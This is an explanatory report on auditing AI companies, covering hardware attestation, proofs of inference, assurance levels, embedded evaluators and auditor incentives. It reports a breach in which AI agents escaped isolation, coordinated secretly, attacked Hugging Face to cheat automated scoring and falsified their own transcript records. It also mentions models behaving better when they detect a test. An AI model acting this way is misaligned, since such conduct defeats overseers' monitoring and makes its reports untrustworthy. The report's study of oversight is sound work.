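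Secure hardware offers another kind of protection. Some modern chips can run a program in a sealed environment and issue a signed statement of which software is running there, which is called remote attestation. *AViD Workshop 2026* describes this as a way to prove that nobody has tampered with the code on an AI chip. In one design, a server releases the key to encrypted data only to a trusted environment. Anthropic is exploring versions in which outside parties approve the trusted code and run their own key servers, so that the company would no longer be the only one deciding what is secure.

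This protection reduces performance fairly little. Song (2026), in *FlashProve-Next*, cites measurements on Nvidia's H100 chip, where secure mode reduced throughput by 2.9% with 64 simultaneous requests and by 15.4% with one. The main weakness is that everyone has to trust the chip's manufacturer. The method also works only on particular chips, and Song notes that it does not extend to Google's TPUs or Amazon's Trainium.

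### Proving which model gave the answer

A cryptographic proof can show that an answer came from a particular model without anyone having to trust the chip's manufacturer. The company first publishes a commitment, a short code that fixes the model's weights without revealing them. When the model answers a prompt, the company produces a proof that the committed weights gave that answer to that prompt. Anyone can check the proof without seeing the weights, and a "zero-knowledge" proof also reveals nothing else about them.

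Until recently this was far too slow. *DiFR (2025)* cites a system that took about 800 seconds to prove one pass through a model with 13 billion parameters. A pass produces one token (a word or part of a word), so proving a reply of 2,000 tokens would have taken about 18 days.

Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (November 2026) introduced FlashProve, which can prove that an answer came from a model with 400 billion parameters without revealing the weights. According to Song, proving takes 71 to 93 times as long as a normal server needs to process the same prompt. Solberg (2026), in *Sable*, notes that FlashProve works on stretches of 1,024 tokens and by default checks only one output token per stretch.

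Solberg's own system, Sable, generates a proof for a whole reply. Proving 4,096 tokens for a model with 32 billion parameters took 92.5 seconds on one chip and cost about 6.4 cents. Generating a proof takes 41 to 50 times as long as the original computation. The proofs are not zero-knowledge, and about 19,000 of them would leak a closed model's weights, so Sable suits models whose weights are already public.

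An auditor doesn't need a proof of every answer. At Sable's price, proving the 2,995 clean trials needed to rule out a failure rate of 0.1% would cost about $190. To check that customers get the model that was tested, the auditor could demand proofs for a random sample of real answers. A sample of 299 would have a 95% chance of catching a company that had swapped the model for 1% of answers, and the proofs would cost about $19. The company must not know which answers it will have to prove until it has sent them. Proofs for larger or closed models would cost more, but at these prices the human auditors' time would probably still be the larger expense.

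More seriously, FlashProve and Sable's proofs do not cover the model as companies normally run it. Ordinary models use approximate decimal arithmetic, and the rounding varies slightly with the hardware and the number of requests. A proof needs an exact calculation, so both systems substitute a version that uses whole numbers. In one test, Solberg's version chose the same next token as the original 86.3% of the time. For the proof to apply to the model customers use, a company would have to serve them the whole-number version.

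Song's system, FlashProve-Next, avoids the substitution by checking random pieces of the normal calculation. At its default setting, however, a company could skip almost half of the computation and still pass. Lowering that tolerance to a tenth makes the proof take about 6.6 times as much computation. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference (2026)* describes a spot check that takes milliseconds, compared with 388 seconds for a full proof. But each check covers only one path through the network and discloses the weights along it.

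No proof of this kind shows that a model is safe. The company can prove that the model gave certain answers even if the model detected the test and behaved better than usual. A proof about the CV tool's model also wouldn't cover the cut-off score that an employer applies afterwards.

### Matching access to the legal question

| Legal question | Access needed |
|---|---|
| Does a hiring tool select women at 80% of the men's rate or more? | Black-box access, with enough representative applications and the employer's cut-off score |
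| Did the company follow the required procedures? | Outside-the-box access to records, code, data and staff |
| Could an attacker get dangerous help from the model? | White-box or de facto white-box access, including retraining if others could retrain it |
| Does the model deceive its users? | Black-box tests and some activations, with people checking whatever the detectors flag |
| Do customers get the model that the auditor tested? | Secure hardware or cryptographic proofs, without disclosure of the weights |

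A law that simply grants "access to the model" would give too much for the first question and too little for the second. Goyal and colleagues recommend that rules specify access, data and computing power together for each purpose. Brundage and colleagues would also vary access with the level of assurance the audit is supposed to give.

Under the EU's AI Act, notified bodies get internal access only after other checks have failed. That order works for measuring a fairness gap, because an auditor can see when the sample is too small and ask for more data. But when answers are manipulated, an auditor who sees only outputs may never get a sign that the other checks have failed. Legislators could fix this by letting auditors demand activations or proofs for a small random sample of answers without first showing grounds for suspicion.

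## Levels of assurance and audits of frontier developers

Two auditors can reach the same conclusion about a company after very different amounts of work, such as a week testing a single model or three months among the company's engineers. Accountants therefore state a level of assurance in each report, and researchers have proposed a similar scale for frontier developers. Since late July 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic have let outside assessors work inside their offices, which gives some idea of the level of assurance reached in practice.

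### Limited and reasonable assurance

Financial auditors mainly offer two levels of assurance. The audit of a company's annual accounts gives reasonable assurance. The auditor tests the company's controls, inspects a sample of transactions and confirms balances directly with banks and customers, then gives an opinion that the accounts present a fair picture. A review of quarterly or half-year results usually gives only limited assurance. The reviewer mostly questions managers and looks for figures that don't fit together, then concludes only that nothing came to their attention to suggest that the accounts are wrong.

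Suppose a frontier developer claims that nobody has stolen its model's weights this year. For limited assurance, an auditor might interview the head of security, read the incident log and report finding no sign of a theft. For reasonable assurance, the auditor would also trace a sample of file transfers, check that the alarms work and get records directly from the company's cloud provider. Accountants treat reasonable assurance as high but never certain because, for example, several managers working together might still forge enough evidence to deceive the auditor.

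A high level of assurance doesn't make up for a weak criterion. The rules for DSA audits call for reasonable assurance, but that assurance is worth less when the audited company supplies its own definitions, as Meta did for Facebook.

### Four levels for frontier developers

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which differ mainly in how much the auditor accepts without checking. At the lower levels, the auditor depends on information from the company and can draw conclusions mainly about one system. At higher levels, the auditor tests more of the assumptions and examines the whole company. The illustrative conclusions below all concern a claim that the company's AI agents have never escaped from their test environment.

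| Level | The auditor's work | Example of a clean conclusion | Readiness in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Examines a particular system, relying heavily on what the company provides | This model did not escape from the environment we were given | The peak of current practice |
| AAL-2 | Sees more non-public information, relies less on the company's statements and considers risks across the company | The company's controls and incident records support its claim | A near-term goal for the leading companies |
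| AAL-3 | Takes still fewer assumptions on trust | Records we gathered ourselves show no escape | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | Rules out any deception by the company that would change the conclusion | No escape took place, and the company could not have hidden one from us | Not yet feasible |

An AAL-1 auditor could miss an escape by a model that the company never handed over. An AAL-2 auditor would probably learn that the other model existed, but could still miss the escape if the company had deleted the records and its staff all gave the same false account. AAL-3 would make that deception harder but not impossible. Even AAL-4 protects only against dishonesty by the company. If nobody yet knows how to detect a certain kind of escape, an honest company can unknowingly make a false claim and an excellent auditor can confirm it.

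Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 for every company whose systems are within about a year of the best, and AAL-2 soon for companies closest to the frontier. They also want auditors to state the conditions under which each conclusion holds, and conclusions to lapse automatically when those conditions change. Auditors would review slow-changing matters such as governance periodically and return after a major release or serious incident, while automated monitoring would track daily changes.

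### Why the audit covers the whole company

An auditor can test a model thoroughly and still misjudge the danger. The model might refuse every dangerous request while the company keeps its weights on a poorly protected server, or while staff use a more powerful version that the auditor never saw. Brundage and colleagues call this an abstraction error, which means reaching a wrong conclusion by judging a whole system from only part of it.

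Under this proposal, auditors would examine a company's software, computing hardware and governance together. The audits would cover four kinds of risk: deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour by the AI, theft of models or data, and social harms such as addiction to AI. No single audit has to cover all four, but someone should check each one. This would be far more work than evaluating a model, and companies would have to share much more than they are used to.

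### The Hugging Face inquiry

The breach of Hugging Face in July 2026 shows why a company's unreleased systems matter to an audit. OpenAI was running tens of thousands of agents on hacking exercises, and most of those involved in the attack used an internal model. OpenAI meant to keep the agents isolated from one another, but they found a way to communicate through software OpenAI used to distribute program packages. An audit limited to OpenAI's public products would not have covered the internal model or the package software.

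METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), the outside inquiry's report, describes more cooperation than is suggested by Goyal and colleagues' summary of six days and seven agreed questions. Two METR staff and a contractor from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, planned a two-day visit at the end of July. They started with about 285 transcripts of agents' runs, which OpenAI had picked by searching for signs of the intrusion. When they pointed out gaps in the data, OpenAI invited them back twice and supplied a broader set, bringing the total to about 1,300. They also spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers.

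The seven questions covered which models took part, what instructions they had, what they did and in what order, how they reasoned, whether they hid their actions, whether they worked together, and whether the exercise had encouraged them. OpenAI requested the last question. METR found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. Many had received tasks that were unintentionally impossible. The agents seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automatic scoring worked so they could cheat it.

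The agents also interfered with the evidence. In about 7% of the transcripts, an agent made the record show one command while a different one ran. The cases METR noticed were small experiments, but METR could not rule out that it had missed more sophisticated ones. Auditors of frontier developers therefore have to guard against false records from the models as well as from the company.

There were more than a thousand transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long. This was too much for three people to read, so they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents and spent roughly $400,000 in free credits from OpenAI. METR describes these agents as often unreliable. They included OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, also one of the models involved in the breach. Nothing suggests that Sol covered anything up, but repeating a sample of the analysis with another company's model would have made the result easier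 to trust.

The inquiry's biggest limitation was its scope. OpenAI chose the period it covered and agreed with METR to leave out the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the security breach and the quality of the planned repairs. Agents had been using unauthorised message boards in training since May, before the period began, and the compromise of OpenAI's own systems continued after it ended. The inquiry is a good account of what the agents did in one week of July, but an auditor would also have to judge whether OpenAI had controlled them properly.

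According to The Decoder, METR thinks that investigators need to be able to run every model involved, reproduce the behaviour, interview staff and search the training data for similar incidents if an investigation is to be thorough. In this case METR had the interviews and most of the relevant transcripts, but could not run the main model. OpenAI said it had deactivated the model and closed it to its own researchers too, which was a sensible safety measure but prevented anyone from testing whether the model would repeat the behaviour.

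### METR at Anthropic

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised an embedded team of outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access". He compared the evaluators to the supervisors that some regulators place inside banks. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a team from METR had started to receive this access. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the team's six members use Anthropic's equipment, workspace and internal tools. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) explains that Anthropic cannot veto the team's reports but can require redactions.

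The first large result came on 5 November, from an assessment that began before the announcement. METR wanted to know how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, because if a company's models improve much faster than expected, its safety measures may become inadequate. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR used the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff for eleven weeks. METR held about 15 interviews and reviewed data on benchmarks, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI.

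METR's central estimate was that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks at about twice their earlier rate. On Anthropic's main benchmark index, the ratio was 1.9 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8), but it fell to 1.4 when METR included other developers' models. METR would not have been surprised by a true ratio near 1.3 or 3. It guessed that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration. Better access gave METR more evidence, but much of it could be interpreted in more than one way.

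The public cannot check most of the reasoning behind METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to a note in the report, Anthropic could redact any non-public information and removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic's stated reason was that the information could help other developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk, disclose that the report had been redacted, and list the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

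"Any non-public information" covers nearly everything an embedded assessor learns, so a ban on vetoes is worth much less without the right to disclose redactions. Even with that right, readers have to trust METR's judgement, much as investors trust an auditor who has seen a company's bank statements. But investors at least know which auditing standards the auditor followed and which regulator can punish a bad audit.

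METR's access revealed a gap between what Anthropic published and what it believed. In its public August risk report, Anthropic wrote that AI was making its research faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that in the private version, Anthropic put its central estimate just under two and considered a higher figure plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators. The public statement was consistent with that figure but gave readers the wrong impression of how close Anthropic was to two.

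In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. This review is closer to an audit than the estimate of acceleration is, because METR checked a company's claim against evidence and a stated threshold. It appeared 16 weeks after 15 July, a long time for a company improving its models at that speed.

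On Brundage and colleagues' scale, the work at Anthropic involved more access to private data and staff than AAL-1, but it was narrower than AAL-2. It examined one kind of risk and did not assess, for example, whether Anthropic could protect its model weights from theft.

### OpenAI's four agreements

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, also promised employee-like access in September. On 16 November the company announced four narrower arrangements in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*.

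Apollo Research, which studies whether models secretly work against their developers, has a team of six at OpenAI for four months, according to its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). The team will test four claims: that training did not reward such subversion, that strong tests do not provoke it, that models have not attempted it in internal use, and that monitors could detect the reasoning behind it. These are unusually good audit criteria because each could turn out to be false.

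Transluce, a non-profit research lab, will spend six weeks reviewing the tests that OpenAI uses to find deception and similar behaviour. In *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, Transluce warns that its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards a model for successful results. METR can set its own priorities within that run.

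Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of models, has a different role. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes OpenAI as saying that Goodfire's main audience is OpenAI's own researchers, and thinks the arrangement resembles contract work. That comparison seems fair. Goodfire may do a lot for safety by helping OpenAI fix its models, but the public should not treat its work as an independent check on OpenAI.

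| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Internal tools, private data and staff | Selected models, training records, monitoring systems and researchers | A handful of models, selected tests, past transcripts and safety documents |
| Publication | METR publishes its results, and Anthropic has no veto | Two reports, with limits on what staff have said | One report, with nothing on models used only inside OpenAI |
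| Company's power to redact | Any non-public information, in the November assessment | Confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable | Intellectual property and other non-public information |
| What the assessor can disclose about limits | Whether Anthropic redacted anything, and whether findings depended on it | How redactions and refusals affected its conclusions | Which requests for access OpenAI refused, and the effect of refusals and redactions |

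OpenAI can also ask its assessors to delay publication. Some delay is reasonable when a report describes a weakness that attackers could use before the company fixes it.

Two of the other restrictions could hide serious problems. Under one of them, Apollo cannot publish what it learns from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. This keeps rumours out of the reports, but it could also keep out a real incident that an employee describes and no document records. Apollo can at least reveal that OpenAI refused to confirm a statement.

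The ban on Transluce publishing results about internal-only models is worse. The main model in the Hugging Face breach was internal, so under these terms Transluce could not have published its findings about that model. A safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the full findings, which gives the company's overseers useful information, but outsiders will have to trust them to act on it.

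Critics also object to the assessors' limited access to employees. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, told NPR (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026) that only two of the four assessors seem able to speak to employees and none can read OpenAI's internal messages. If an employee who is not on a pre-approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantial conversation, a condition a whistleblower is unlikely to accept. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to others, that no standards for embedded assessment exist yet, and that it expects to deepen these relationships.

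### The arguments over embedding

Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that external evaluators should work inside the company. Outsiders have usually tested the final version of a model shortly before release, but a model can cause harm while the company is still training it or using it internally. Many risks also depend on the company's monitoring and its response to warnings, which a test of the model cannot measure. Apollo has an interest in this argument because embedding gives it better material for its research. But the Hugging Face breach supports the argument, since a test at release could not have prevented an attack that took place during development.

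The first objection to embedding concerns independence. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is not. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and it shares a research centre with some of those employees. Gyges also argues that the rules for financial auditors would probably disqualify METR, that it has too few staff, and that Anthropic can withdraw its access at any time. A bank, by contrast, cannot remove its supervisor over an unwelcome report.

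In its account of the Hugging Face inquiry, METR says its researchers knew that a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders to investigate the next incident. METR admits that this affected "judgment calls" in drafting, editing and redaction, but stands by its conclusions. Few auditors would be so candid, but readers still cannot tell what a less cautious team would have written.

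There is also evidence that METR will contradict the companies it assesses. It published its view that Anthropic might have crossed the warning threshold. After an earlier review of Anthropic's February risk report, METR (2026) expected the company to revise the public version. METR also takes no payment for this work. Capture is still a reasonable fear, especially because both disagreements came when METR judged the actual danger to be low. Nobody has seen how the arrangement holds up when an assessor wants to publish something that could stop a major release.

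A separate problem is that much of this work is concentrated in one organisation, METR. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and METR then investigated the Hugging Face breach and joined both embedded programmes. Its staff have learned things a newcomer could not, and they can compare companies. But if METR consistently overlooks something, the same mistake could affect judgements about several leading developers. Staff from METR, Apollo and Transluce also contributed to Brundage and colleagues' paper, so the people proposing the standards overlap with those doing the work.

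Goyal and colleagues contrast a small group of embedded evaluators with deep access and a larger group of outside auditors who are more independent but see less. The two groups can check each other. An embedded team might determine which internal models exist and what the records contain, and a separate auditor could then test a sample of the team's conclusions on site. The company would have to admit the auditor and could not choose the sample.

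### Which claims justify the highest levels

AAL-4 would cost more than AAL-2 mainly because the auditor could no longer assume that records and staff are basically honest. The extra cost is worthwhile only if deception is a large part of the problem. Suppose that companies make 1,000 safety claims, of which 100 are false, and that an AAL-2 audit catches 80% of honest mistakes but only 20% of deliberate lies, while an AAL-4 audit catches the same share of mistakes and every lie. For every ten false claims that are lies, the AAL-4 audit would catch eight more than the AAL-2 audit.

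| False claims | Missed at AAL-2 | Missed at AAL-4 |
|---|---|---|
| 90 mistakes and 10 lies | 26 | 18 |
| 50 mistakes and 50 lies | 50 | 10 |

The higher level removes less than a third of the missed claims if there are few liars, and four-fifths if there are many. With few liars, the auditor might do more good by spending the money on better tests for mistakes. These numbers are invented, and nobody knows the real share of lies, but the incentive to lie clearly varies from one claim to another.

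AAL-1 is often enough for a claim about a chatbot's rate of wrong answers, because customers and researchers can repeat the test and may soon catch a company that lies. A claim about how a company responds to safety warnings needs something like AAL-2, because the evidence is in private records and staff accounts. An auditor who sees plenty of both will detect most ordinary failures.

The strongest candidates for AAL-4 are claims that would be very valuable to fake, dangerous if false and hard for outsiders to check later. A promise to slow AI development is a good example. Amodei described embedded evaluators as the key step in verifying commitments to pace development. A company that secretly kept training at full speed could overtake every rival that kept its word, so rivals would need much better evidence than interviews and selected records. A claim that a company has shut down a dangerous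 model and kept no working copy would need similarly strong evidence.

AAL-4 assurance for an entire company may not be possible for years, but it can be much easier to reach for a single claim. To verify a limit on training, an auditor might combine tamper-resistant records from the chips with electricity data and unannounced visits to data centres, without learning everything about the company's research. Brundage and colleagues want the leading companies to start pilots now, first of AAL-3 and later of AAL-4. A narrow claim about computing power would be a sensible first test, provided the auditor can also find out whether the company has undeclared data centres.

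## Who chooses, pays and checks the auditor

OpenAI chose its own embedded assessors, and in New York each employer hires the auditor of its own hiring tool. Most auditors in other industries are also hired by the companies they audit, which gives them a reason to be lenient however much access they have. An experiment in India showed that auditors become much more honest when someone other than the audited company hires, pays and checks them. The experiment relied on a cheap way to catch false reports, but such a method exists for only some AI rules.

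### The conflict of interest

The worry is that an auditor earns more by being lenient than by being honest, which follows if four premises are true. The company under audit picks and pays the auditor. The auditor wants more work from this client and from others who hear how it behaves. Clients prefer an auditor that passes them. A false pass seldom comes to light, because hardly anyone examines the same thing again.

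Suppose that keeping a client is worth $500,000 in future fees, and that a false pass raises the auditor's chance of keeping it by 60 percentage points. The false pass is then worth $300,000 on average. If discovery would cost the auditor $5 million, an auditor that cares only about money will give the false pass whenever the chance of discovery is below 6%. In general, leniency pays when

*gV* > *qL*,

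where *g* is the gain in the chance of keeping the client, *V* is the client's value, *q* is the chance of discovery and *L* is the loss if it happens. These figures are invented, but the formula is useful for comparing remedies, because most of them work by changing one of the four quantities.

The premises don't hold everywhere, since a company may want a strict auditor if its customers trust only strict ones. But credit ratings offer some evidence for the worry that auditors favor the companies that pay them. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) cites a study of companies rated by two agencies, one paid by the companies and the other by investors. The ratings differed more when the agency paid by the companies seemed to have more business at stake.

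An AI auditor's reward may be access instead of money. METR takes no fee for its work at Anthropic, but it would lose its best source of evidence if Anthropic stopped inviting it, so *V* is large even though the price is zero. Small assessors that charge fees can come to depend on a few AI companies. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* calls these assessors' funding "brittle and unsustainable".

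### The Gujarat experiment

Since 1996 the Indian state of Gujarat has required its more polluting factories to have a yearly environmental audit. For the plants in this study, a private firm visits three times a year, measures pollution and reports to the state regulator. The regulator recertified audit teams every two years and could strike off a firm for false reports, and no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row. Yet regulators, auditors and factories all told the researchers that the reports were unreliable. Plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees ($480) for an audit, while a proper one at a textile plant cost about 40,000, so some auditors were probably inventing readings.

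Duflo and colleagues ran a two-year trial with the regulator, covering the audits for 2009 and 2010. The sample was all 473 plants in the regions of Ahmedabad and Surat that needed an audit of this kind. The researchers put about half of them, chosen at random, into a reformed system with four changes:

- the researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random;
- a central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a small profit;
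- engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks;
- in the second year, the most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

Near the end of the trial, the colleges also repeated readings at a sample of plants under the old system, without warning the auditors.

| Share of pollution readings within the legal limit | Old system | Reformed system |
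|---|---|---|
| Auditors' reports | 85% | 67% |
| Repeat measurements | 56% | 62% |
| Difference | 29 points | 5 points |

Under the old system, 44% of readings were over the limit but auditors reported only 15% as over, so they disclosed at most about a third of the violations. Under the reformed system they disclosed up to 86%. The old system's false readings clustered just below the limit. For particulates (soot and dust), 73% of auditors' readings fell in that range, compared with 19% of the repeat measurements. A reading just below the limit lets the plant pass without looking suspiciously low.

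Some audit firms worked in both systems at once, and the same firm reported more pollution at the plants in the reformed system, so the reform did not work by finding more honest auditors. The researchers tested the four changes only as a package, so nobody can say how much each contributed. But reported pollution jumped when the bonus for accuracy began, which suggests that the bonus had an effect of its own.

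Plants in the reformed system also polluted less. About six months after the last audits, their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower than at the other plants, which J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution* reports as a 28% fall. Almost all of the improvement was in water pollution and came from the dirtiest plants. The share of readings within the limit hardly changed. This fits how the regulator punished violations. It often issued closure warnings or ordered the electricity cut off when a plant's pollution was more than ten times the limit, but rarely when it was slightly over.

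Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimate that the reform cost $1,300 per plant and brought benefits worth $7,300. They also warn that two years may be too short to judge it, because the colleges might eventually collude with the auditors. In 2015 Gujarat adopted random assignment across the state. According to J-PAL, software now picks the auditor, so neither the plant nor the regulator chooses, and plants pay a fixed price.

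### What carries over to AI

The most useful finding for AI is that the same audit firms behaved differently when they worked under different terms. Firms that audit AI have the same reasons to please clients as firms that audit factories. Gujarat's experience also suggests that an AI regulator could treat a market price too low to cover the cost of an audit as a warning sign.

The repeat measurements are harder to copy when an audit relies on judgement. A bias test of a CV-screening tool is easy to repeat, perhaps easier than a chimney reading, because a second auditor can run the same version of the tool on the same applications, as long as the law makes someone keep both. But many conclusions about frontier developers are judgements, such as whether a company responded adequately to a safety warning. Two competent auditors might disagree about that, so a mismatch wouldn't show that either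 had been dishonest. Paying them to agree would reward guessing the conventional answer. A second team could still check the facts behind the judgement, including whether the interviews took place and whether the auditor left out evidence against the company.

Another difficulty is that there are only a handful of frontier developers and few organisations able to assess them, whereas Gujarat had 42 audit firms for its 473 plants in the first year. An assessor may also need weeks to learn how a developer's systems work. Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors for longer than a year where getting to know a client is expensive.

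Honest reports reduced pollution in Gujarat because the regulator punished the worst offenders. Under New York's Local Law 144, an employer can publish a very poor impact ratio and keep using the hiring tool, so the same reform there might improve the reports without improving the tools.

### Enron and PIP

Arthur Andersen audited Enron, an energy company that collapsed in 2001 after hiding debts and inflating profits for years. In 2000 Enron paid Andersen about $25 million for auditing and $27 million for other work, including consulting. Andersen's staff knew about much of the doubtful accounting. When one of the firm's own experts objected to it, Enron complained and Andersen took him off the account. Enron's fees were less than 1% of Andersen's worldwide revenue, so the firm as a whole had far more to lose than to gain from approving doubtful accounts. But the partners who made the decisions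 about Enron's audits depended on its business.

For about a decade, the French company PIP filled most of its breast implants with cheap industrial silicone instead of the approved medical gel. The German firm TÜV Rheinland, PIP's notified body, had certified the company's quality system and design documents. TÜV announced its visits in advance, and PIP's staff hid the industrial silicone before the inspectors arrived. By the time French government inspectors discovered the fraud in 2010, hundreds of thousands of women had the implants. The EU's top court ruled in 2017 that the rules then in force required notified bodies to make surprise visits, test the implants or inspect purchase records only if something suggested a problem.

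PIP and Enron each chose and paid their auditor, but the two audits failed for different reasons. Enron's auditor, Andersen, saw the evidence and gave way to its client, while PIP's, TÜV Rheinland, never saw the evidence. A randomly assigned auditor might have stood up to Enron, but it would probably still have missed the silicone at PIP if it had announced its visits as TÜV did. Accordingly, the EU responded to PIP by requiring surprise visits and product tests, and the US responded to Enron mostly by changing auditors' incentives and supervision. An AI regulator has to guard against both failures, because a vendor can also easily hide evidence by giving its auditor a different version of the tool from the one customers use.

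### Rules on money and jobs

After Enron, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 barred auditors of US public companies from selling most kinds of consulting to their audit clients. Regulators can also stop fees from depending on the result. Duflo and colleagues note that in 2008 New York's attorney general got credit rating agencies to agree to take payment up front. These measures are cheap and sensible, but they leave the main incentive in place, because an auditor with a fixed fee and no other work for the client still wants next year's contract.

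Non-profit evaluators have a different version of the problem, since their donors may own shares in AI companies. The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of twelve research organisations, has called for evaluators to be "meaningfully independent". In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, Bak-Coleman (2026) finds that its members have close ties to the AI industry through wealthy donors, the donors' foundations, and staff who move between member organisations and the industry. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, he objects that the forum's rules let donors keep undisclosed stakes in AI companies. Requiring disclosure would be an easy improvement. Banning donors with such stakes is harder to justify, because evaluators might have to replace the lost donations with fees from the companies they assess.

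Cooling-off periods restrict people from moving between auditor and client. Sarbanes-Oxley generally bars a firm from auditing a company that has hired a member of the firm's audit team into a top financial job within the past year. According to Bak-Coleman, the forum's check on evaluators' employment misses recent jobs, past consulting and pending job offers. The objection to long cooling-off periods is that most people who understand frontier models learned about them at a frontier developer, and their knowledge soon goes out of date. Regulators could set different rules for evaluators who move to AI companies and for AI company staff who become evaluators. Banning evaluators from negotiating a job with a company while they assess it would remove a direct temptation and restrict them very little. Barring former AI company employees from assessing any AI company for two years would exclude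 many of the best candidates, so it may be enough to bar them from assessing their old employer.

Rotation forces a company to change auditors every few years. Three former heads of the US securities regulator supported it after Enron, but Congress required it only for the partners in charge of audits, not for their firms. Gujarat already had a three-year limit when its auditors were concealing most violations. Rotation does little if the company can choose another lenient firm.

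### Taking the choice away from the company

With pooled funding, companies pay into a common fund that pays the auditors. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a single body to handle funding, accreditation and independence, because companies now test their own AI systems or choose who does. Such a fund could also pay for auditors' computing. METR's inquiry into the Hugging Face breach relied on free credits from OpenAI, the company under investigation.

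Paying auditors from a pool moves the pressure to whoever controls the pool. Companies could lobby to keep its budget small, or a government could cut it after an embarrassing report. A flat fee also rewards auditors for doing as little as possible, so Gujarat combined it with repeat measurements. If companies still choose their auditors, pooled payment achieves little, because lenient firms will get more assignments.

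Having the regulator assign the auditor addresses this by cutting *g* to almost nothing. In the EU, the Commission already appoints the notified body for some AI systems that its AI Office supervises. Companies can fairly object that an assigned auditor may lack the right skills or be a security risk, particularly if it will see model weights. A regulator might also favour its friends. Choosing at random from a list of qualified, security-cleared firms would answer most of these objections, if the company could also reject a firm with a documented conflict, such as work for a competitor. If only two or three firms qualify, however, each can expect to get the client back soon, so some of the incentive to please it returns.

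### Licences, liability and inspection

Accreditation, for example against ISO/IEC 42006, is formal recognition that an auditor is competent. The European think tank interface wants the EU's AI Office to run an accreditation scheme for evaluators of general-purpose AI. California's SB 813 takes a similar approach. According to the California State Assembly's *SB 813* analysis, it defines an independent verification organization as an AI auditor that a state agency has designated for its expertise. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, asks who audits the AI auditors and sees a "giant loophole" in a White House deal with AI companies. Desai's firm sells accredited AI assurance, so it would gain from a rule requiring such assurance.

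Accreditation can exclude incompetent firms, but it doesn't guarantee reliable audits. The regulator had certified every private auditor in the Gujarat trial, and TÜV Rheinland was an official notified body. Accreditation also protects established firms from new competitors, and introducing it too early may entrench today's weak testing methods.

Liability raises *L* by letting victims of a bad audit sue the auditor, but it works slowly. French appeal courts held TÜV Rheinland liable to some of the women with PIP implants in 2021, eleven years after inspectors found the silicone. A rejected job applicant would also struggle to prove that a better audit would have led to an interview. Heavy liability can make auditors say less, and fear of legal trouble may be one reason why auditors under the Digital Services Act withheld so many conclusions. Holding auditors liable only for dishonesty or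 serious carelessness would limit this effect.

The largest possible penalty is closing the firm, as happened to Andersen in 2002 after a criminal conviction that the Supreme Court later overturned. This left only four large accounting firms, and regulators have since had good reason not to lose another. If three organisations did all the assessments of frontier developers, a threat to close one would be similarly hard to believe.

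Sarbanes-Oxley also created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) to oversee auditors. It decides which firms may audit public companies, inspects samples of their work and can fine them, so it raises both *q* and *L*. In 2023 its inspectors concluded that auditors had lacked enough evidence for their opinion in 46% of the audits reviewed, though the board deliberately picks many of the riskier ones.

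Inspecting auditors can also fail. KPMG's US firm hired staff from the PCAOB and obtained confidential lists of the audits that the board planned to inspect, which gave KPMG a chance to improve the files beforehand. The US securities regulator fined KPMG $50 million in 2019. Inspectors therefore need their own cooling-off rules, and inspections have to be a surprise. Having someone audit the PCAOB in turn need not make the cost keep growing, because each layer has to examine only a sample of the work below it. For AI, the greater difficulty is hiring inspectors who are good enough to find an auditor's mistakes.

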